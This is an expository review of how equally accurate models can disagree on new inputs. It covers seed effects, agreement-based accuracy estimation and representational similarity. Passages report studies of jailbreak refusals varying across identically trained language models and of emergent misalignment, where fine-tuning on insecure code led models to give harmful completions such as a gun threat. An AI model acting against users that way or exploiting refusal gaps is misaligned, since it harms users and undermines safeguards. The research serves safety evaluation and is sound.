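Models with equal accuracy can be right about different cases, even on familiar inputs. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 21,736 (36%) labeled one CIFAR-10 image correctly, and whether a network did so depended on its random seed. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, which Teney and colleagues define as several models fitting the data but making conflicting predictions on familiar inputs, as distinct from new ones. The set of all models of a given type whose error is below some threshold is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

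Suppose a bank has two loan-approval models that are equally accurate but make mistakes on different applicants. One model would approve some applicants whom the other would reject, and the test scores would give the bank no reason to prefer either.

The share of examples on which some models disagree also grows with the number of models compared. On the familiar examples in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, any two models disagreed on only 6.9% of labels, but on 28% of examples, some of the 100 models were right and others were wrong.

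Disagreement between retrained networks can be useful. Among images that 30% to 40% of the networks label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern, and Jordan builds on it to predict how much test scores will vary between runs. In principle, someone affected by a decision could use the same share to measure how uncertain the decision was. However, the finding concerns familiar inputs, and retraining a system many times is expensive.

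Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how strongly each model linked professions with gender and compared this with the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a difference that choosing a model by its accuracy would not have revealed.

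Retraining with new seeds probably underestimates how different equally accurate models can be, since it samples only the models that training tends to produce. Teney and colleagues search for different ones deliberately. They train several models together and add a penalty whenever two of them respond to the same small changes in an input. If v and w are the directions in which a small change in the input most affects the two models' outputs, the penalty is

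cos²(v, w) = (v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w))

which is zero when the directions are at right angles. A second penalty keeps the models from relying on changes that would never occur in natural images. Three models trained in this way to answer questions about pictures gave identical answers on most training and validation examples, even though they relied on different parts of the pictures.

### Language models trained from different seeds

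The models behind chatbots acquire most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied five pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that different runs gave to the next token.

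At first all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between about step 16 and step 256 they became much more alike, as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

Every model's predictions improved throughout, even as the runs diverged. To see how this is possible, suppose that two models each give the right word a probability of 10% in two contexts. Later, one gives it 80% in the first context and still 10% in the second, and the other does the reverse. Both now predict better on average, but they disagree more.

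The runs differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they differed more at the end of training than at the start, so they would probably differ more in a setting full of words that were rare in training. These measurements used text from the familiar source. Fehlauer and colleagues also compared the runs on separate pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and found that the runs became more and less alike in broadly the same phases.

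The most direct evidence about safety behaviour comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, three times for each collection. They gave every model the same further training, including training to refuse harmful requests, once with each of two seeds, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts that did not overlap with the refusal training, and recorded how often the model refused.

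The correlation between two models' refusal rates on individual prompts, corrected for sampling noise, was 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of the later training. It was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same text, and 0.779 when the text also differed. The order was the same for all 25 collections.

The square of the correlation between two models' rates is the share of variation in one model's rates that a straight line can predict from the other's. That share is about 97% for models from the same pretraining run and about 66% for models that share only the data. The correlation between models from separate runs was still high, probably because some requests are easier than others for any model to refuse. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in overall level, so if one model refused every prompt exactly 10 percentage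 points more often than another, their correlation would be 1.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the seed or the particular run was responsible. They pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, which kept the starting parameters and the order of the text the same. Only the hardware, software and tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic could vary. Models from these reruns correlated with models from the original run and with each other at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for models from separate runs than to the figure for models from the same run. In a separate comparison, sharing only the starting parameters or only the order of the text made no measurable difference. Two developers who followed the same instructions exactly could therefore end up with models that refuse different requests.

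An automated classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, but it often missed refusals, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models by hand. Correlations were still higher between models that shared a run, by 0.156 with the human labels and by 0.203 with the classifier's labels for the same responses. Neither figure was corrected for noise. The interval around the 0.156 difference was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excluded zero.

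For some behaviour, the fine-tuning seed matters more than the pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed predictions on ordinary language tasks more than a new pretraining seed did. The variation among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models also came entirely from fine-tuning, since the models all started from the same pretrained parameters.

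### The same narrow training with different broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. The training examples do not determine how a model will behave on such new inputs, because they are consistent with learning only to write bad code and with learning something more general, such as to act against the user.

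Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, on the same 5,400 programming examples, one with insecure code and the other with secure code. They gave both versions 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as power, harm and deception, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well aligned they were. In one sentence, the speaker had been betrayed. The version trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code had the speaker threaten the betrayer with a gun.

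Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the fine-tuning with a second seed and counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models met this standard under both seeds, three under only one seed, and the other seven under neither.

| Model | Parameters | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
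| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The number of models that changed under only one seed depends partly on the significance threshold. Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same drop under its first seed as Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's drop was significant. Two seeds per model are too few to tell how often a third would give a different result. Still, the drop for Llama-3.1-70B was twice as large under one seed as under the other, which suggests that the seed matters.

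Several of the seven models without a significant drop, including two of OpenAI's open models, had still acquired nearly all of the skill of writing insecure code by the end of training. Training also made some of the seven less truthful on a separate test. A developer who looked only at the quality of the insecure code would have missed these differences.

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. This agreement is less surprising than the disagreement after training on code, because the medical examples, like many of the test sentences, were about harming people. The results also depend on when training stops. In five of the seven cases of misalignment after training on code, a version saved earlier had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet significantly worse than its secure counterpart.

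### Does scale reduce the variation?

The variation might shrink as models grow. If larger models predict text better, they should approach the same correct probabilities and therefore each other. Fehlauer and colleagues found this on familiar text, where the larger models became alike faster late in training. A lower disagreement rate e also lowers the bound C·e for any given C.

The evidence on new inputs is mixed. Copies of BiT disagreed with one another less than copies of ResNet-50 did, but this may be partly because the BiT copies all started from the same pretrained parameters, while each ResNet-50 was trained from scratch. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied more among the BiT copies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points against 0.2 for ResNet-50.

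Larger models can also be less stable to train. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. He estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. He treats the larger model's result as an exceptional case of unstable training, and other researchers have proposed training settings that reduce the instability. The comparison shows that size alone does not make runs reach similar accuracy, but it is weak evidence about well-tuned models.

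Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison of refusals at three model sizes, using one collection of text. The refusals of models from different pretraining runs correlated at 0.784 with 150 million parameters, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with a billion. Three sizes are too few to show whether the small rise at the largest size is the start of a trend.

Larger models tended to develop more severe emergent misalignment. Across the 12 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size is an estimate, the correlation between the number of parameters and the average drop in alignment score was 0.67. The two open models that became misaligned under two seeds both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the largest models sometimes generalized the harmful lesson more consistently. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, was significantly misaligned under only one of its two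 seeds, so the outcome could depend on chance even at that size.

Fine-tuning an existing model with two seeds takes far less computation than pretraining it twice, so experiments that repeat the whole training process use much smaller models. Chang and colleagues cite one project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, varying only the starting parameters. Each run took about 15,000 graphics processor-hours (the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran).

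## When does agreement on familiar inputs carry over to new ones?

Retrained models can behave differently on new inputs, but how much they differ is often predictable. Two models tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong, and their agreement on new inputs often closely tracks their agreement on familiar ones. Where these patterns hold, developers can estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting without labelling any inputs there.

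### Why disagreement can equal error

Two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that networks trained on separate samples of data usually disagree at a rate close to their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the error and disagreement rates were both about 8%.

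Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble here is every model that the training procedure could return, all given the same input. It is calibrated if answers that get a given share of the models' votes are right that share of the time.

Suppose that 80% of members label a photograph "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two members drawn at random disagree if one says "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability

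0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The chance that one random member is wrong depends on the animal. It is 20% if the photograph shows a cat and 80% if it shows a dog. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the photographs with this vote show cats and 20% show dogs, so the expected error across them is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

At a vote share of q, both quantities equal 2q(1 − q). Since they match at every vote share, they also match over the whole set of inputs. In effect, the true label is distributed like the vote of one more member. Jiang and colleagues call this result the generalisation disagreement equality and extend it to any number of classes, where calibration only has to hold on average across the classes.

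Disagreement can be a useful estimate of error even when the two are not exactly equal. Jiang and colleagues define a calibration error, which adds up the gaps between vote shares and actual frequencies, and prove that disagreement and error cannot differ by more than this amount. They trained 100 networks from different starting parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7%, a gap of 3 percentage points, while the calibration error allowed almost 10. The theorem describes an average over many pairs of networks, but a single pair usually came close to it, and Jiang and colleagues do not fully explain why.

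### How calibration breaks

Calibration on familiar inputs does not ensure calibration on new ones. If only half of the photographs with an 80–20 vote for "cat" show cats in the new setting, the expected error rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The members still disagree with probability 0.32, because their votes are still split 80–20.

Disagreement between models underestimates their error most when they all make the same mistake. On McCoy and colleagues' passive sentences, any two copies of BERT disagreed at most 8% of the time, although each was wrong at least 96% of the time.

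Low disagreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless there is separate evidence of calibration. High disagreement is stronger evidence of inaccuracy, because when two models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. If two models disagree on 30% of such questions, their error rates average at least 15%, regardless of calibration.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two networks still matches their error when the inputs change. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error for every combination of styles except training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.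 Jiang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think calibration may be a safe assumption on familiar inputs.

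Models' disagreement rate doesn't always equal their error rate, even on familiar inputs. On familiar examples, McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed less than half as often as they were wrong. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about two thirds as often as they were wrong, on both ImageNet and ObjectNet. Because that ratio barely changed between the two datasets, a developer who knew in advance that it would hold could have estimated the error on ObjectNet from the disagreement there.

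### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more general relation of this kind. Earlier work by Miller and colleagues had plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar inputs against their accuracy on new ones, with one point for each model. For many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Baek and colleagues added a point for each pair of models, with the pair's agreement on familiar inputs on one axis and its agreement on new inputs on the other. Where the accuracies formed a line, the agreements did too, and for neural networks the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept:

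Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new inputs) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new inputs) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar inputs) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64). It spreads out values near 0% and 100%, which makes the lines fit better.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A pair of networks on this line that agrees on 95% of ordinary images would agree on about 88% of foggy ones, and a pair that agrees on 90% would agree on about 81%. In this case, higher agreement on familiar inputs carries over, although some of it is lost.

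The agreement line can be fitted without labels, so it can be used in place of the accuracy line. A developer runs several networks on familiar and new inputs, fits a line to the agreement between pairs, and applies that line to each network's accuracy on labelled familiar inputs to estimate its accuracy on the new ones. For a network that is 95% accurate on ordinary images, the estimate in fog would be 88.3%. The actual accuracy line, with a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, gives 87.4%. A more elaborate version of the method also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new inputs, and needs at least three networks.

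Baek and colleagues studied more than 20 changes of dataset and hundreds of networks of many designs. The table gives some of their results. R² measures how well a line fits, with 1 as a perfect fit. The last two columns show by how many percentage points, on average, each of two methods misjudged accuracy on the new inputs. The first is the more elaborate line method, and the second takes the disagreement rate itself as the error rate.

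| New inputs | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Line method | Disagreement as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 images with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |
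| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |

The linear relationship does not hold in the last two rows. On the tissue images, networks with the same accuracy on familiar images had very different accuracies on new ones, as one would expect from underspecification. Agreement was about as scattered as accuracy, so a developer could see from unlabelled images alone that the estimate was unreliable. Baek and colleagues consider this warning the method's main advantage over competing methods, which give no sign of when they will fail.

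The generalisation disagreement equality does not explain these lines, since its proof covers only models trained by the same procedure. Baek and colleagues also paired networks of different designs and networks saved at different points in a single training run. They did not find matching lines for other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They offer no theory of why neural networks differ and do not claim that the pattern is universal.

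### How well the estimates hold up

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest independent test. It compares ten ways of estimating accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of new inputs, two of text and the rest of images. A method counted as effective on a set if the rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7. This correlation is 1 if the method puts the models in exactly the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. The method based on agreement lines was effective on 20 of the 29 sets, more than any other method.

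The agreement method did worst where the new inputs broke a misleading association in the training data. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues tested the models on blond men, whom the models tend to classify confidently as not blond, and the method's rank correlation was 0.16. It was −0.53 for chest X-rays of women who were ill and −0.64 for the tissue images from other hospitals, so in those two cases the models with the best estimated performance tended to perform worst. Models that rely on the same misleading feature can agree with each other and still be wrong, as the copies of BERT were on passive sentences.

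Yu and colleagues checked whether the failures came from testing on a small group. They divided PACS by object type, which produces groups without a strong misleading association. The agreement method's correlations for the seven groups ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They conclude that misleading associations play a key part in the failures.

The agreement method also did very well on ObjectNet, with a correlation of 0.97, although D'Amour and colleagues had found that ResNet-50 copies differed there by more than chance. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues ranked 109 published models of different designs, whose accuracies vary widely. The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, well below the method's typical error of one or two points. The method can therefore help a developer choose between designs, but probably not between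 copies of the same design trained with different seeds.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) object in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* that many agreement methods need several models. They prefer scores that use only one model's probabilities and are higher when the model is confident about each input and spreads its answers across all the classes. The best in their tests was the nuclear norm, a number calculated from the table of a model's probabilities for all the inputs. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, however, the nuclear norm passed on only 7 of the 29 sets, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the choice of models and data. Baek and colleagues avoided training several models by comparing versions of one network saved during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

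All these estimates require a sample of the new inputs. A developer who has collected foggy images can fit a line for fog, but that line does not give the slope or intercept for other weather conditions.

### When independently trained models must agree

The results so far are patterns that researchers observed and, in the case of the equality, a theorem whose main condition is hard to check. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* instead proves limits on how far two models can disagree if they are both nearly as good as models of their size can be. It covers models that predict a quantity, and measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two predictions:

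D(f₁, f₂) = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²]

The proof starts from what happens when someone averages two models. Suppose that a house is worth $300,000 and two models value it at $290,000 and $320,000. In thousands of dollars, their squared errors are 100 and 400, with a mean of 250. The average of the two predictions is $305,000, which has a squared error of only 25. The improvement of 225 is exactly a quarter of the squared difference between the models, 30² = 900. This holds for any two models, with MSE as the mean squared error and f̄ as the average of the two:

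D(f₁, f₂) = 2(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄))

Two models that disagree a lot can therefore improve a lot by averaging. If no such improvement is possible, they must already agree. Two neural networks with n internal units each can run side by side as one network with 2n units that outputs their average, so the average cannot be better than the best network of size 2n. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network of size n can reach. If both models have errors within ε of R_n, then

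D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + ε)

For example, suppose the true values lie between 0 and 1, R_n is 0.050, R_2n is 0.048 and ε is 0.001. Then D is at most 0.012, and the typical difference between two predictions is at most about 0.11.

The theorem requires both models to be close to the best possible network of their size, of any design. They need not be accurate or have similar parameters or designs. Developers can estimate the benefit of doubling the size by training networks of both sizes, but they cannot easily tell how far a network is from the best one. If ordinary training produces networks far from the best, ε is large and the limit is weak.

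How quickly the limit on disagreement falls depends on the learning curve. If errors lie between 0 and 1, doubling a model's size can reduce the best error by α or more at most 1/α times, so at some size doubling must reduce it by less than α. In practice, the best error at size n, R_n, often follows a power law, R_n ≈ R* + c·n^(−γ), where R* is the error that no increase in size removes. The gap between R_n and R_2n shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). *Model Agreement via Anchoring* gives typical values of γ between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Halving the gap requires a network 4 times as large if γ is 0.5, and about a million times as large if γ is 0.05.

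Similar results hold for regression trees, with depth in place of size, and for two ways of combining models. In stacking, which fits a weighted sum to the predictions of k separately trained models, the expected disagreement is at most four times the improvement from using 2k models instead of k. In gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, the limit on disagreement after k steps falls in proportion to 1/k, apart from a term for imperfect steps.

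The guarantee applies on average over the distribution that produced the training data. If no input is more than C times as likely in a new setting as in the familiar one, the earlier argument limits the average squared disagreement there to C·D. With C = 10, the example's limit rises from 0.012 to 0.12, which allows typical differences of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem sets no limit on disagreement about inputs that never occur in the familiar setting.

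Models with high error can agree almost perfectly under the anchoring theorem, whereas the generalisation disagreement equality makes disagreement equal to error. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other 30%. Every good classifier would answer "disease", so the classifiers would never disagree but would each be wrong 30% of the time. The equality assumes that the ensemble is calibrated in Jiang and colleagues' sense, and this one is not, because all its members vote for an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

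### Predicting where models will disagree

An average agreement rate does not show which inputs two models will disagree on. Suppose a hospital replaces a screening model with a retrained copy, and an agreement line correctly predicts that the two will agree on 95% of 10,000 new patients. The result changes for 500 patients, who could be spread evenly across the hospital or all come from one clinic with a new scanner.

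The equality between disagreement and error also holds only on average. Nakkiran and Bansal found that on many inputs the models disagreed more often than they erred, on many others they erred more often than they disagreed, and the differences cancelled out. So the inputs were not all either so easy that every model got them right or so hard that every model guessed, since the two rates would then have matched on each input.

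Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, tried to predict from a single model how much models disagree on individual inputs. They measured disagreement in the models' representations rather than their answers. For each image, they found the 50 ImageNet training images whose representations in one model were most similar to its own, and did the same in other models. If two models share 20 of the 50 neighbours, their agreement score on that image is 0.4. They then trained a small network to predict this score from one model's representation of the image.

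The researchers mainly used three image models: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels; and a classifier trained on labelled photographs. On new photographs from ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on which model's internal representations were used for the prediction. When they used CLIP's representations to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation was 0.58. So some images are hard for models to represent consistently, and one model's representations can be used to partly predict which ones.

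The predictions became less reliable under distribution shift. On nine other image collections, without further training, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement ranged from 0.41 (for satellite images) to 0.66. As more random noise was added to ImageNet photographs, the correlation stayed above 0.72 at the first three noise levels, then fell to 0.65 and 0.39 at the next two. At the last level, a linear fit to the predicted scores explains only about 16% of the variation in measured agreement, compared with more than 50% at the first.

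Differences in neighbours are also only loosely related to mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's representations and compared each image's predicted disagreement with the error in the classifier's probabilities. The rank correlation averaged 0.21 over the nine collections, compared with 0.18 for measured disagreement. They did not test whether the models are more likely to give different answers for images whose neighbours differ.

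## Do systems that give the same answers work the same way inside?

Developers would have more reason to expect two models to agree on new inputs if they knew that both reach their answers in the same way. But even networks simple enough to analyse completely can give the same answers while working differently inside, and they can work alike inside but respond differently to new inputs.

### How researchers compare the insides of two models

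A layer's representation of an input is a list of numbers, one from each of its units. Comparing two models unit by unit makes little sense, because the seventh unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Researchers usually compare how each model relates inputs to one another. Suppose that two models each have a layer with two units:

| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
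| Dog | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Truck | (−3, −3) | (−3, 3) |

Model 2's representations are Model 1's rotated by 90 degrees, so no picture has the same representation in both models. But in both models, the dot product of two representations, a common measure of their similarity, is 4 for the cat and the dog and −9 for either animal and the truck. A similarity matrix lists the dot products for every pair of inputs. Representational similarity analysis, a related method, compares the rank order of the distances between inputs.

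Centred kernel alignment (CKA) reduces the comparison to one score. If K and L are the two similarity matrices, calculated after subtracting each unit's average activity, then

CKA(K, L) = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

The two models above have a CKA score of 1 because CKA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale. It does not ignore uneven stretching, so if the second unit of Model 2 were ten times as active, CKA would fall to about 0.97. Linear regression, which predicts one model's activity from the other's with a weighted sum, would still fit perfectly because the weights can undo the stretch. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) argues that similarity depends on the kind of map the comparison allows. Two representations that no linear map connects may match under a more flexible one.

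Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's representations. An engineer feeds the early layers of model f into the late layers of model g through a simple map T, and trains only T:

h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

If g is 90% accurate on its own and the stitched model is 81% accurate, the stitching score is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. The test needs to run in both directions because a layer's input can always replace its output, with the layer itself doing the conversion, but the output may have lost information that can't be recovered.

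### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or the kind of data they process, such as pictures or text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of one reality behind many appearances.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists other signs of convergence. Neural networks seem to contain representations of concepts that people recognize, and engineers can merge separate models into one that works. Merging is weaker evidence because the models are usually fine-tuned versions of the same original. Convergence might also come from shared data, since most current models learn from text, photographs and code that people made. If so, it might not extend to other kinds of input.

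The evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can look more alike without being so, one of which is width. If two layers of d units respond to n inputs at random and independently, their CKA, a measure of similarity, is about d/(d + n). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,000. In a wide layer, random representations of different inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so the two layers' matrices of similarities between inputs look nearly the same.

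Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score rises by chance alone. Researchers can correct both problems by repeatedly shuffling which input goes with which representation in one model, recalculating the score each time, and counting only the similarity that exceeds the shuffled scores.

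After this correction, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), similarity largely stops growing with model size on CKA and two other measures of overall geometry. It still grows on measures of whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Matching overall geometry would guarantee matching neighbourhoods, but models can have matching neighbourhoods without matching overall geometry, just as two maps can place the same villages around each town but put the towns in different places.

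The dispute isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend in CKA can vanish because of how the correction treats the highest score across layers, so overall geometry may still converge. They add that the original evidence came from neighbour overlap, a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

If neighbourhoods do converge, two capable models will probably group a new photograph with the same familiar ones. That is some reason to expect similar answers, but only for inputs like those used to measure the overlap.

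### Exactly equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask what two models' output probabilities imply about their representations. They consider models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the final representation of input x, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M numbers for each possible answer y. Language models that predict the next token and many classifiers have this form.

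A theorem from earlier work covers two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that give exactly the same probabilities to every answer on every input. It also requires that the first model satisfy a diversity condition, which means roughly that its representations and its answer vectors g(y) use all M dimensions. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every x,

f(x) = A f′(x)

The proof is short. For any answer y and a fixed reference answer y₀,

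log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Under the diversity condition, there are M answers for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. These give M equations, enough to calculate f(x) from f′(x). The condition requires more than M possible answers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily meets this requirement because it chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has far fewer dimensions.

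The theorem is of limited use for predicting behaviour on new inputs, since it assumes that the two models give equal outputs on those inputs as well as on familiar ones. The proof works on one input at a time, so if two models match only on familiar inputs, it shows that their representations match on those inputs, up to the map A, but not whether they match on others.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the conclusion fails when the outputs are only nearly equal. For any positive number, however small, there are two models with an average Kullback-Leibler divergence below that number, but no linear map connects their representations. In their construction, all the vectors g(y) have the same length ρ, and each input's representation is closer in direction to its answer's vector than to any other answer's. The second model has the same vectors but assigns them to different answers. For example,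 "truck" might lie between "automobile" and "ship" in one model and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other.

When ρ is small, models shown a picture of a truck also give some probability to the neighbouring answers, so their outputs differ. As ρ grows, both models give "truck" nearly all the probability. They still rank the other answers differently, but those answers have so little probability that they barely affect the divergence. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

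Two classifiers can therefore both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations. Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with two-dimensional representations (M = 2). Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but they arranged the classes in different orders, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is not a direct example of the theorem, because the divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. Also, in two dimensions the classes can hardly be arranged except around a circle.

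The neglected probabilities could matter on new inputs. One model might classify a blurred truck as a ship and the other as a horse, though Nielsen and colleagues did not test this. They propose a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives weight to unlikely answers. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity is measured on a scale where 0 means a match and values near 1 mean almost no relation. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the bound to apply.

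On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. These results concern only the last layer, and nobody has proved a comparable theorem for earlier layers.

### Linear networks, where function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks simple enough to describe every solution exactly. Their networks multiply an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, and multiply that by W₂ to get the output:

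h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels. Each representation h becomes Qh, which also changes the similarity matrix unless Q is a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to find a network that solved its task perfectly and whose representations of the training items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

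Similar representations on familiar inputs do not ensure similar outputs on new ones either. Suppose two networks each receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in training. One computes h = x₁, the other computes h = x₁ + 5x₂, and both output h. On the input (3, 0), both represent the input as 3 and output 3. On (3, 1), the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 8. Their representations match whenever x₂ is 0, so training never determined the weight on x₂.

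Braun and colleagues divide the perfect solutions by what they keep small, besides the error. Their equations imply the following for two networks of the same type trained on the same data:

| What the solutions keep small | Similarity matrix on training inputs | Outputs on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Nearly unrestricted | Can differ |
| The overall input-output function | Nearly unrestricted | Identical |
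| Hidden activity and output weights | Identical | Can differ |
| All the weights | Identical | Identical |
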